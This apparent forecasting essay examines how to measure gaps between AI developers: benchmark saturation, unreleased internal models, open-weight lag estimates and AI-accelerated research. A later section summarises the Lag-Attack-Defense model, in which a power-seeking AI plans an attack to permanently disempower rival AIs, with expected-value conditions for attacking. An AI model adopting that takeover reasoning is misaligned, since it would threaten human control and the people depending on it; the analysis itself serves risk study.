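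If GDPx is a better guide than Arena, two companies are well ahead of the third, and the clustering on Arena hides the gap. GDPx has only existed since November 2026, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

### Easy tests, unequal budgets and refusals

A test hides the gap between two models when both get nearly full marks. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, two models five ECI points apart would score 50% and 74% if the weaker model's capability matched the benchmark's difficulty, but 96% and 98.5% if it were fifteen points above. Some tests meant to be very hard already have this problem. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Flawed questions make small differences near the top even less reliable. In one review that Stanford HAI cites, 42% of the questions flagged for checking in GSM8K,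 a popular mathematics test, were invalid.

Scores also depend on how much computing a model does for each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 a task on its index at the maximum effort setting and $2.72 at the next one down. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 topped that index but averaged 45 minutes a task and produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Part of its lead may therefore come from doing more computing for each task. A difference in scores can also understate an improvement when the newer model is faster. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes a task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75.

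Two measurements of the gap are useful, one with each model at its best setting and one with every model limited to the same cost per task. The first is more relevant to whether a developer could make a discovery that nobody else can, and the second to whether it could take over the market.

Safeguards can lower a model's score as well. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 routed about 8% of tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Other testers got refusals instead, and had to decide whether to count them as failures. Suppose a model could solve 70% of the tasks in a test but refuses 8% of all tasks, regardless of difficulty. Counting refusals as failures lowers its score to about 64%, and a rival with weaker safeguards might appear to have caught up.

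### Models that outsiders cannot test

The public gap covers only models that outsiders can test, which is its most serious problem. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased mathematics system from Google, but has no ECI score for either. Even a released product can differ from what its developer uses. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos.

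Developers benefit from their models before anyone else does. In pre-release testing, Fable 5.2 helped Anthropic's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Outsiders sometimes hear about unreleased models. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing. This was two days before Fable 5.2's release, so the model may have been Fable 5.2 or something stronger. The proof shows that a capable model existed, but not how far ahead of OpenAI's unreleased models it was.

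If two developers' models improve at about the same rate, the hidden lead depends on how long each of them waits before releasing a model:

internal lead = public lead + leader's release delay − rival's release delay

Suppose two developers' public models are equally capable. One developer uses each new model internally for five months before releasing it, and the other for one month. The first is four months ahead internally, or 4.7 points at the usual rate of progress. If it extended its delay to a year, its lead would grow to eleven months with no public sign of it.

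When a developer releases a model, the most useful thing it could disclose is the date its staff first used the model for their own work. Outsiders could then calculate the delay between internal use and release without learning anything about models still in development. They would also see whether one developer was holding its models back for longer each year, as in Hoffman's scenario of a leader that stops selling its advances.

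These dates would not cover models that a developer never releases. For those, an outside evaluator would have to test every developer's best internal model on the same day, with the same private tasks, the same budget and the safeguards switched off. The evaluator could publish only the gaps between the models. Current practice is far from this. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, recently published an assessment of Anthropic with a graph of the progress of its models, some of them unreleased, but *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that METR was allowed to share almost none of the data. The graph also used Anthropic's own version of ECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation of that name, notes that these scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

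Developers could also publish how well their models do in-house work. OpenAI and Google have started to. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared their figures with estimates extrapolated from ECI scores. The estimated length of task that models can complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A lead on benchmarks may therefore matter much less in practice than it seems to. But the two companies' figures can't be used to rank them unless both give their models similar tasks and count success in the same way.

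Voluntary disclosures are likely to be selective. A developer that is behind has a reason to advertise its best internal result, while one that is far ahead may keep quiet to avoid alarming governments or rivals. Silence from the leader is therefore weak evidence of whether its lead is large or small.

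## Measuring how fast open-weight models catch up

A closed model gives its developer less power if outsiders can download one nearly as good. If AI is converging toward one agent, open-weight models should fall further behind the best closed ones each year, or developers should stop releasing weights. Estimates of this lag in 2026 ranged from about three to ten months, largely because people measured it differently.

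### Starting and stopping the clock

The simplest method is to pick a benchmark score and measure the time between when a closed model first reaches it and when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, was the first model to reach certain scores on several benchmarks. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which reached the same scores, on January 20, 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

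The lag between a single pair of models could be a fluke, so researchers collected about 110 lags in a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks. They set a threshold every five percentage points on most tests, and counted each pair of models only once per benchmark because one strong model can pass several thresholds at once. They also discarded a lag if a model missing from the results would probably have passed the threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the researchers overruled it in some cases, always to keep a lag it had discarded.

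Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which tends to make the measured lag too long. If nobody tests the first open model that could pass a threshold, the lag is measured to the date a later one passes. Testing more closed models also makes it more likely that one passes early with a lucky score, so the lag is measured from too early a date.

The time an open-weight model takes to catch up should be measured to the day its weights are released, even if the developer has already been selling access. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot began selling access to that model on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days before the weights were released. Measuring to October 23 would have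 given 52 days, but Moonshot could still have cut off any user during the other 12 days.

Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for the same model on December 3, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. A forecaster who wants to notice that releases have stopped needs this second figure, which grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, while the lag at release stays at 64 days.

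### Looking backward and looking forward

A forecaster plotting a trend in lags has to choose whether to date each lag by its start or its end. The backward-looking version assigns R1's 4.3 months to January 2025, when the gap closed. It measures how far back one must go to find closed models no better than the best open model at that point. The forward-looking version assigns the 4.3 months to September 2024 and measures how long people had to wait for an open equivalent of the best closed model at that time.

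The forward-looking question is usually more interesting, but recent data can't answer it. Suppose closed models reach three new levels in January, and open models reach them after three, six and twelve months. A forecaster who averages the completed lags in August will get 4.5 months, although the true average is seven. Recent lags will always look short for this reason, so a forward-looking chart can seem to show open models catching up when nothing has changed. A partial remedy is to record the unfinished lag as "at least seven months" instead of leaving it out, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

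The backward-looking version uses only completed lags, so it doesn't have this bias. But it covers only abilities that open models have already matched. If closed models made a leap that open models took three years to match, the backward-looking lag would not reflect that delay until the three years had passed. It can also make a model look further behind than it is, because a model that passes several thresholds at once also closes the oldest gaps. For example, Kimi K2.5 has a lag of about ten months at one threshold of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, although it was less than ten months behind overall.

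### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot, and it disappeared temporarily in mid-2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with the best closed model. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI put the average at four months. This rise is very weak evidence that the lag is lengthening, because four months is well within the earlier range and Epoch AI had also changed its calculation, from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

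The same 2026 estimate includes a gap of eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At the usual pace of about 14 points a year, that was worth:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

The lag is shorter than this mainly because Epoch AI uses a generous rule for when an open model has caught up. It recalculates all the scores many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. A model that is probably worse can therefore count as having caught up.

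Kimi K2.6, whose weights came out on April 20, 2026, shows how much the rule can matter. It scored 151.6 on ECI as calculated that May. The first closed model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on November 18, 2025, and scored 153.5. At face value, the scores give a lag of 153 days, or five months. But K2.6 might beat Gemini 3 Pro, and perhaps also GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), in 5% of the recalculations. If so, the lag would be counted from February 5, 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9, and would be 74 days, or 2.4 months.

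Epoch AI reports that its average lag would rise from four months to six if an open model had to score higher than the closed model to count as caught up. The remaining difference from 6.9 months is small and could easily arise because closed models improve in jumps rather than by a steady 14 points a year.

The stricter rule is better for tracking a trend. A model with few test results has a very uncertain score, so it is more likely to count as level with a better model under the 5% rule. The measured lag could therefore shrink just because people were testing open models less.

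### Why other estimates differ

Several groups have measured the lag on other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested skill at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry used a version of ECI to measure the cyber lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and The Decoder reports a third cyber estimate, by Lyptus Research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. Raschka used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

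| Estimate | What the tests cover | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Nine public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Eight private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyberattacks | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattacks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
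| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Raschka | General capability | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

The widest difference in the table is between public and private tests. Developers can read the questions in a public test, so they may train on them, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on similar questions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed-model developers do, because a reputation for keeping up helps them raise money. It also argues that closed models tend to be more useful than open models with similar scores. If so, the lag in everyday work could be even longer than on the private tests.

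However, private tests may exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some of the private tests also weren't completely private. For example, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, which could have raised its scores and caused the lag to be measured from too early a date. The true lag is probably somewhere between the two sets of results, but the private ones seem more relevant to forecasting, since most real problems don't appear in published tests.

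Raschka's figure is the shortest partly because of its date. Moonshot's previous large model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no better open model had appeared by November 3, the lag that day was more than six months. On November 4 it was 64 days. The average lag over a year is much more informative than the lag on any single day.

AISI measured a longer lag on long tasks than on short ones. It gave models 70 short tasks and also "ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier. On one range, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and because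 a model can stall by lacking a particular hacking skill or by losing track of a long plan.

In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so by its tests open models were catching up. In the 17-benchmark analysis, by contrast, the lag had grown since R1's release in January 2025. Epoch AI's average barely changed. Together, the three measures show no clear trend, which is mild evidence against convergence.

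All of these figures describe past progress. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

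The same lag in months can also correspond to different gaps in ability. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and it estimated that open models lagged closed ones by the same 5.7 months. The best open models could therefore complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. If progress sped up and the lag stayed the same, the gap in ability would grow.

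For some purposes, it hardly matters that an open-weight model is behind the best closed models. Some cyberattacks, for example, are no less effective because better closed models exist. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 for each of six versions.

### Who can run the largest models

Anyone may download the largest open models, but few people can run them. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 3,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 38 of them. At $4.50 an hour each, roughly what Google appears to be paying SpaceX, they would cost about $1.5 million a year. A large company or government could easily pay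 this, but a household could not. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality.

Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best AI. This was the relevant lag for anyone who wanted to rely only on their own hardware.

Most users of large open models pay a hosting company, and the price is often low. AISI calculated that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a host raises its price, customers can move to another host and keep the same model, which is impossible with most closed models.

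But hosts need chips, and five American companies own most of them. Open weights make users less dependent on the developer but may leave them dependent on whoever owns the hardware. Moonshot itself lacked the computing power to meet demand. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Releasing the weights let other companies serve the model on their own chips.

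A useful measure would be how many separately controlled hosts could run the best open model at full quality, and how many would remain if one government told the companies under its authority to stop.

### What people download

The best record of which open models people choose comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download of a model per user per day. Its main trends exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

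Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of open-weight model downloads. Concentration fell sharply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen became popular. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those two had 14% of downloads. All Chinese developers together had 17.1% and American ones 15.8%, while most of the rest went to individuals and international online groups.

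The market was still far from having one dominant supplier. Each of the ten largest publishers had between 2.2% and 16.4% of recent downloads. Their squared shares add up to about 460, and the smaller publishers could add at most about 100. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) was therefore between 460 and 570, the same as in a market with roughly 18 to 22 publishers of equal size.

But a model's publisher is not always its developer. The largest publisher, lmstudio-community, repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. If all of its 16.4% had been Qwen models, Qwen's true share would have been 21% instead of 4.6%. Longpre and colleagues can also credit each download to the original model's developer, which better shows whether one family of models is spreading everywhere.

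Most downloads also have little to do with the best models. Models downloaded in 2025 had a mean of 20.8 billion parameters but a median of only 406 million, about one 7,400th as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Many small models just sort text or recognise images. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, since a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people. Download shares are therefore weak evidence about who could compete with the leading closed developers. Counting the developers with an open model less than a year behind them would be more informative.

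### Whether catching up depends on the leaders

A short lag doesn't prove that open-weight developers could keep up by themselves. They may be relying on distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. A developer that distills a closed model has to wait until that model is on sale, collect its answers and train on them, so it could stay three or four months behind for years. If the leader then stopped selling access, as in Hoffman's scenario, the lag would start to grow when outsiders most needed an alternative.

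Kimi K3.1 Pro provides some evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend heavily on distillation, because it appeared after American developers had strengthened their defences against it (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). Moonshot says Kimi K3's improvements came from its own changes to the model's architecture. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* also attributes K3 to scaling up known methods, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic had.

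The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which came out in July, so much of its ability dates from before the stronger defences. Moonshot also has an incentive to deny copying. A better test would be the next large model that a Chinese developer trains from scratch, using data collected entirely after the defences were introduced. If that model is no further behind the leading models than K3 was, distillation probably wasn't decisive.

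Interconnects expects money to matter more than distillation. It predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will face funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effects on their models will show three to nine months later. It also expects closed developers to gain an advantage by observing how customers use their products for real work. The lag may therefore lengthen in 2027 even without any restrictions.

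Catching up may also depend on access to chips. Epoch AI found that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. So far this gap seems to have hindered training by Chinese developers less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about one-eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. K2.5 scored 148.2 on ECI less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Catching up apparently takes much less computing power than leading, perhaps because the follower already knows which methods work.

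Restrictions on chips could still slow the followers down, and they could cover rentals as well as sales. A developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre instead of importing them, but a government with authority over the data centre or its chips could end the rental.

The effect might show first in how often the developer releases models. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each one is three months behind at release. Its lag grows from three months to nine before each new release, and averages six. If losing the rented chips doubled the interval to a year, the lag would grow to fifteen months and average nine, but the lag measured at release would still be three months.

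If Chinese open models became unavailable, open models from other countries would limit how much the open-weight lag grew. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1, 2026. Raschka found that Ergo was the best American open model and that Claude Fable 5 had reached its level 175 days earlier. If every Chinese open model had disappeared on December 3, the lag would have risen from 93 days to 177, still under half a year. Repeating this calculation each quarter, leaving out one country or developer at a time, would show how much the lag depends on each one.

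Amazon is not a fully independent source, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models. Europe has produced competitive open models too. The French developer Mistral released a version of Mistral Large 2 in November 2024 that scored 128.5 on ECI as calculated in 2025, about five months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed that level. Companies could download the weights, but the licence allowed only non-commercial use.

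Whether open-weight alternatives last depends mostly on who will pay for them, since a developer earns nothing directly when someone else runs its model. Interconnects predicts that governments and other institutions will fund more open models as they grow uneasy about relying on a few companies. It also argues that a ban in one country would not work, because training a model slightly behind the best costs little compared with running AI for millions of customers, and another government could fund the training.

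## Estimating when a lead could become permanent

Developers that fell a few months behind have so far been able to catch up. A leader could end this by using its head start to permanently disable its rivals. Its lead could also keep growing because AI now does part of the research that produces better AI.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two AIs that plan strategically, seek power and pursue goals of their own. An attack, in their model, is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defense in place. Four lengths of time describe the contest:

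- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the rival's takeoff begins than the leader's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan a defense and put it in place.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can complete an attack after TT + AT. The rival starts later, so its defense is ready after LT + TT + DT. The leader prevails if its attack comes first:

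TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

The model gives both AIs the same takeoff time, so it cancels out:

AT < LT + DT

Nobody knows these times precisely, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples in which each one follows a bell curve. The times could be measured in days.

| Lag time | Attack time | Defense time | Probability that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Almost 1 |
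| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

The inputs in this example are illustrative, not estimates. With a lag of 60 days, the leader can attack long before its rival finishes its takeoff. With a lag of 15 days, the rival's defense is ready after about 18 days, but the leader's attack takes about 30. The attack is 12 days too late on average, and the combined uncertainty is only √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the leader is very unlikely to attack in time.

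The condition can be turned around to give the longest lag that a rival can survive:

LT < AT − DT

If an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes three, a rival can be up to 27 days behind the leader and still defend itself in time. But if an attack takes five days and a defense takes eight, even a rival that began its takeoff at the same time as the leader would be three days too late. OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model within about a week in November 2026, but a lag that short is reassuring only if defense is faster than attack.

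Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that attackers may not always have the advantage over defenders. They draw on computer security research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. For example, if a system has 100 weaknesses and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has found the one the attacker will use. A defender with far more resources can find nearly all of them, and may then have the advantage. Which side is favored therefore depends on how much defenders invest and whether they start before any dangerous AI exists.

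Someone who can't estimate how long the lag, the attack and the defense will take can still assign probabilities to their order. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a person who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defense to take days. The leader wins whenever the lag or the defense takes longer than the attack, which this person considers 92% likely. In the remaining 8%, the attack takes longest, but the leader might still win because the lag and the defense together could take longer than the attack. The leader's overall chance of winning is therefore at least 92%.

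### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the first such AI will try to disable the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a strategic, power-seeking AI exists and ask how likely one AI is then to prevail. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the first very capable AI would attack its rivals, and a 92% chance that an attack would succeed, the probability of a takeover by this route is 0.30 × 0.92, or about 28%.

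The simple model also makes eight more specific assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Each AI attacks or defends as soon as it can | The leader may hold back if failure would cost it a lot |
| The leader can only attack and the rival can only defend | Little changes, because a rival that attacks leaves itself open to the leader |
| Each AI knows which of them is ahead | An AI that may be behind has more reason to defend and less reason to attack |
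| There are only two AIs | The leader has to beat every rival in time, so a single winner is less likely |
| Attacks always beat an unfinished defense and never beat a finished one | The outcome also depends on how capable each AI is |
| There is only one round | An attack that fails need not settle the matter; the model does not cover later rounds |
| Neither AI knows what the other has decided | The leader has to consider whether its attack would prompt the rival to defend |
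| The AIs do not bargain | The leader might keep an agreement if it gains enough from trade, which favours several survivors |

Dropping the assumption of automatic attack matters a great deal. Let V be how much the leader values winning, N how much it values not attacking, and F how much it values a failed attack. An AI that maximises expected value will attack if its chance of winning is greater than:

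(N − F) ÷ (V − F)

With V = 100, N = 50 and F = 40, the leader attacks if its chance of success is above 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. If retaliation or the loss of trade lowered F to −400, it would attack only if that chance were above 450 ÷ 500, or 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

More rivals make a single winner less likely. A leader with a 90% chance against each of four rivals has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of beating them all if the outcomes are independent. The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent, because an attack that works against one AI may also work against another with a similar design.

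Bargaining is harder to assess. Two rational AIs might fail to reach a deal even though conflict wastes resources, because each has a reason to lie about its strength and the leader could accept concessions and then attack anyway. A rival that foresees such an attack has little reason to concede anything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think it is reasonable to assume the AIs won't bargain, though they accept that large gains from trade could change the result.

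### A constant lag and a growing gap

Faster progress doesn't by itself lengthen a lag measured in months. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one always three months behind. Their gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a quarter of the yearly pace. The table shows this gap at the recent pace of about 14 points a year and at four times that pace. The last column gives the leader's expected score when the follower scores 50% on a test with the slope of ARC-AGI.

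| Pace of progress | Lag | Gap | Leader's score when the follower scores 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 3 months | 3.5 points | 68% |
| 56 points a year | 3 months | 14 points | 95% |

The change from one pace to the other could easily look like a runaway lead. Suppose a developer's progress quadruples, from 14 to 56 points a year, once its models reach 200 points, because they can then do most of its research. When the leader reaches 200, the follower is at 196.5. Three months later the follower reaches 200, but the leader is already at 214. Both then improve at the same pace, so the gap stays at 14 points. Anyone who converted that gap into months at the old pace would think the lag had grown from three months to twelve. Comparing the dates on which the two developers reached the same level would show that the lag is still three months.

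If both developers sped up on the same day, the lag would shrink. This might happen if the leader sold the model that did its research. The gap would stay at 3.5 points, but at 56 points a year the follower could cover it in about 23 days.

Opinions differ on whether a widening capability gap matters if the time lag stays constant. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss Bostrom's argument that it does. He imagines two projects six months apart that each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Each project takes nine months to reach a "crossover point", then progresses much faster for the last three. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover point, which Bostrom thinks would give it a decisive advantage.

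In the simple Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of this path doesn't affect the result, because a finished defense stops any attacker, however capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the result would change if a more capable AI could break through a defense that would stop an equal. That seems likely, and if so, forecasters need to track both the lag in months and the gap in capability.

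In the model, whether a given lag lets the leader win can also depend on how fast both AIs attack and defend. In the example with a 15-day lag, the rival survives because the attack takes 30 days. If both AIs acted four times as fast, the attack would take 7.5 days and the defense less than one. The rival would still start 15 days late, so the leader would win.

### What makes the lag itself grow

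The lag grows when the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same gain. If the leader goes from 200 to 214 points in three months and the follower takes six, a follower that reached 200 three months after the leader will reach 214 six months after it. If the next 14 points take each of them as long again, the lag will grow to nine months.

Revenue could help make a lead permanent. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes how revenue pays for more computing power, which keeps growth going. He found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies began a year with equal revenue and one grew 3.5-fold while the other grew tenfold, the second would end the year with almost three times as much to spend. But Anthropic started behind, so its faster growth ended OpenAI's lead. Investors can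 also pay for a trailing company's chips before it has the revenue to buy them.

A lead could also become permanent if rivals can't copy the leader's methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an eleven-week study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that it knows things its rivals don't. But those things may not stay secret. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace human researchers, and perhaps the model's weights too. A thief would still need enough chips to use them.

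A country with a large enough lead could also interfere directly with its adversaries' AI development while building up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The paper predicts that China will watch American progress closely, so China might react before the lead became that large.

However, followers often advance more easily than the leader did because they already know which methods work. Millidge (2026) argues that self-improvement is probably too slow for a leader to get far ahead of its rivals before they catch up, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is slow to expand, and the competitors start close together. Millidge also expects weaker agents to form coalitions against any agent that threatens to dominate them.

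### The debate over local and shared gains

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, because each time it redesigned its own thinking, it would get better at the next redesign. He compared this to a nuclear pile, which does little until each splitting atom causes slightly more than one other to split. He also doubted that rival projects could share much of what made their AIs intelligent, since a part of one design might be useless in another.

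Hanson agreed that growth could become very fast, but he pointed out that farming and industry had each greatly sped up the world's growth without any one place taking over, because innovations spread through trade and imitation. He expected intelligence to require a great many tools and a great deal of knowledge, more than one project could produce alone. A small team's improvements would then be minor compared with everyone else's, and it would do better to trade than to work in isolation.

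Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a few deep insights into an AI's design matter most, or a mass of knowledge and components that many people can build and exchange. Modern AI partly supports both views. Training takes enormous amounts of text and many thousands of chips, and successful methods have spread quickly between companies, much as Hanson expected. But one model can write software, discuss law and prove theorems, which is closer to Yudkowsky's general system than to a market of specialised tools.

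The short lags of 2025 and 2026 favour Hanson's view of how gains spread. They are weaker evidence about the stage Yudkowsky had in mind, in which AI does the research with little human help and the leader may have no reason to share that research.

### How fast AI is speeding up research

AI already does a substantial part of the work at the leading developers. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, cover tasks that the company's researchers handed to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these success rates for work the agents did without help:

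| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

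A doubled success rate doesn't mean that research goes twice as fast. Research would go twice as fast if agents did half of all the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, but agents are far from instant.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on well-defined tasks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.9 estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's possible explanations for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others, neither of which would mean that Anthropic is pulling away.

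The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and colleagues work, sharply shortened its forecasts five days after METR's report. Its researchers calculated that progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

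Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, so the new forecast depends heavily on an estimate for one company. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported almost no change in their views. By contrast, Naam finds that between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly than such forecasts imply.

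### From speed to the number of winners

Even a perfect forecast of when AI will take over research would not settle how many winners there will be. If one company had a Superhuman AI Researcher in September 2027, a second might have one by December, or the leader might have shut it out by then. An early date is still slight evidence for convergence, because faster AI can make a constant lag more dangerous. If a forecaster gave arrival in 2027 a probability of 60% under convergence and 50% under stable multipolarity, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and arrival in that year would raise the probability of convergence from 50% to only about 55%.

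Comparisons between developers are more informative. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's agents were improving quickly in the same months. Under stable multipolarity, we would expect rivals to automate their research at about the same time, as these two are doing. But Anthropic counts work in which Claude completes most of a task under human supervision, while OpenAI counts delegated tasks that agents finish alone, so we can't tell from the figures which company is ahead.

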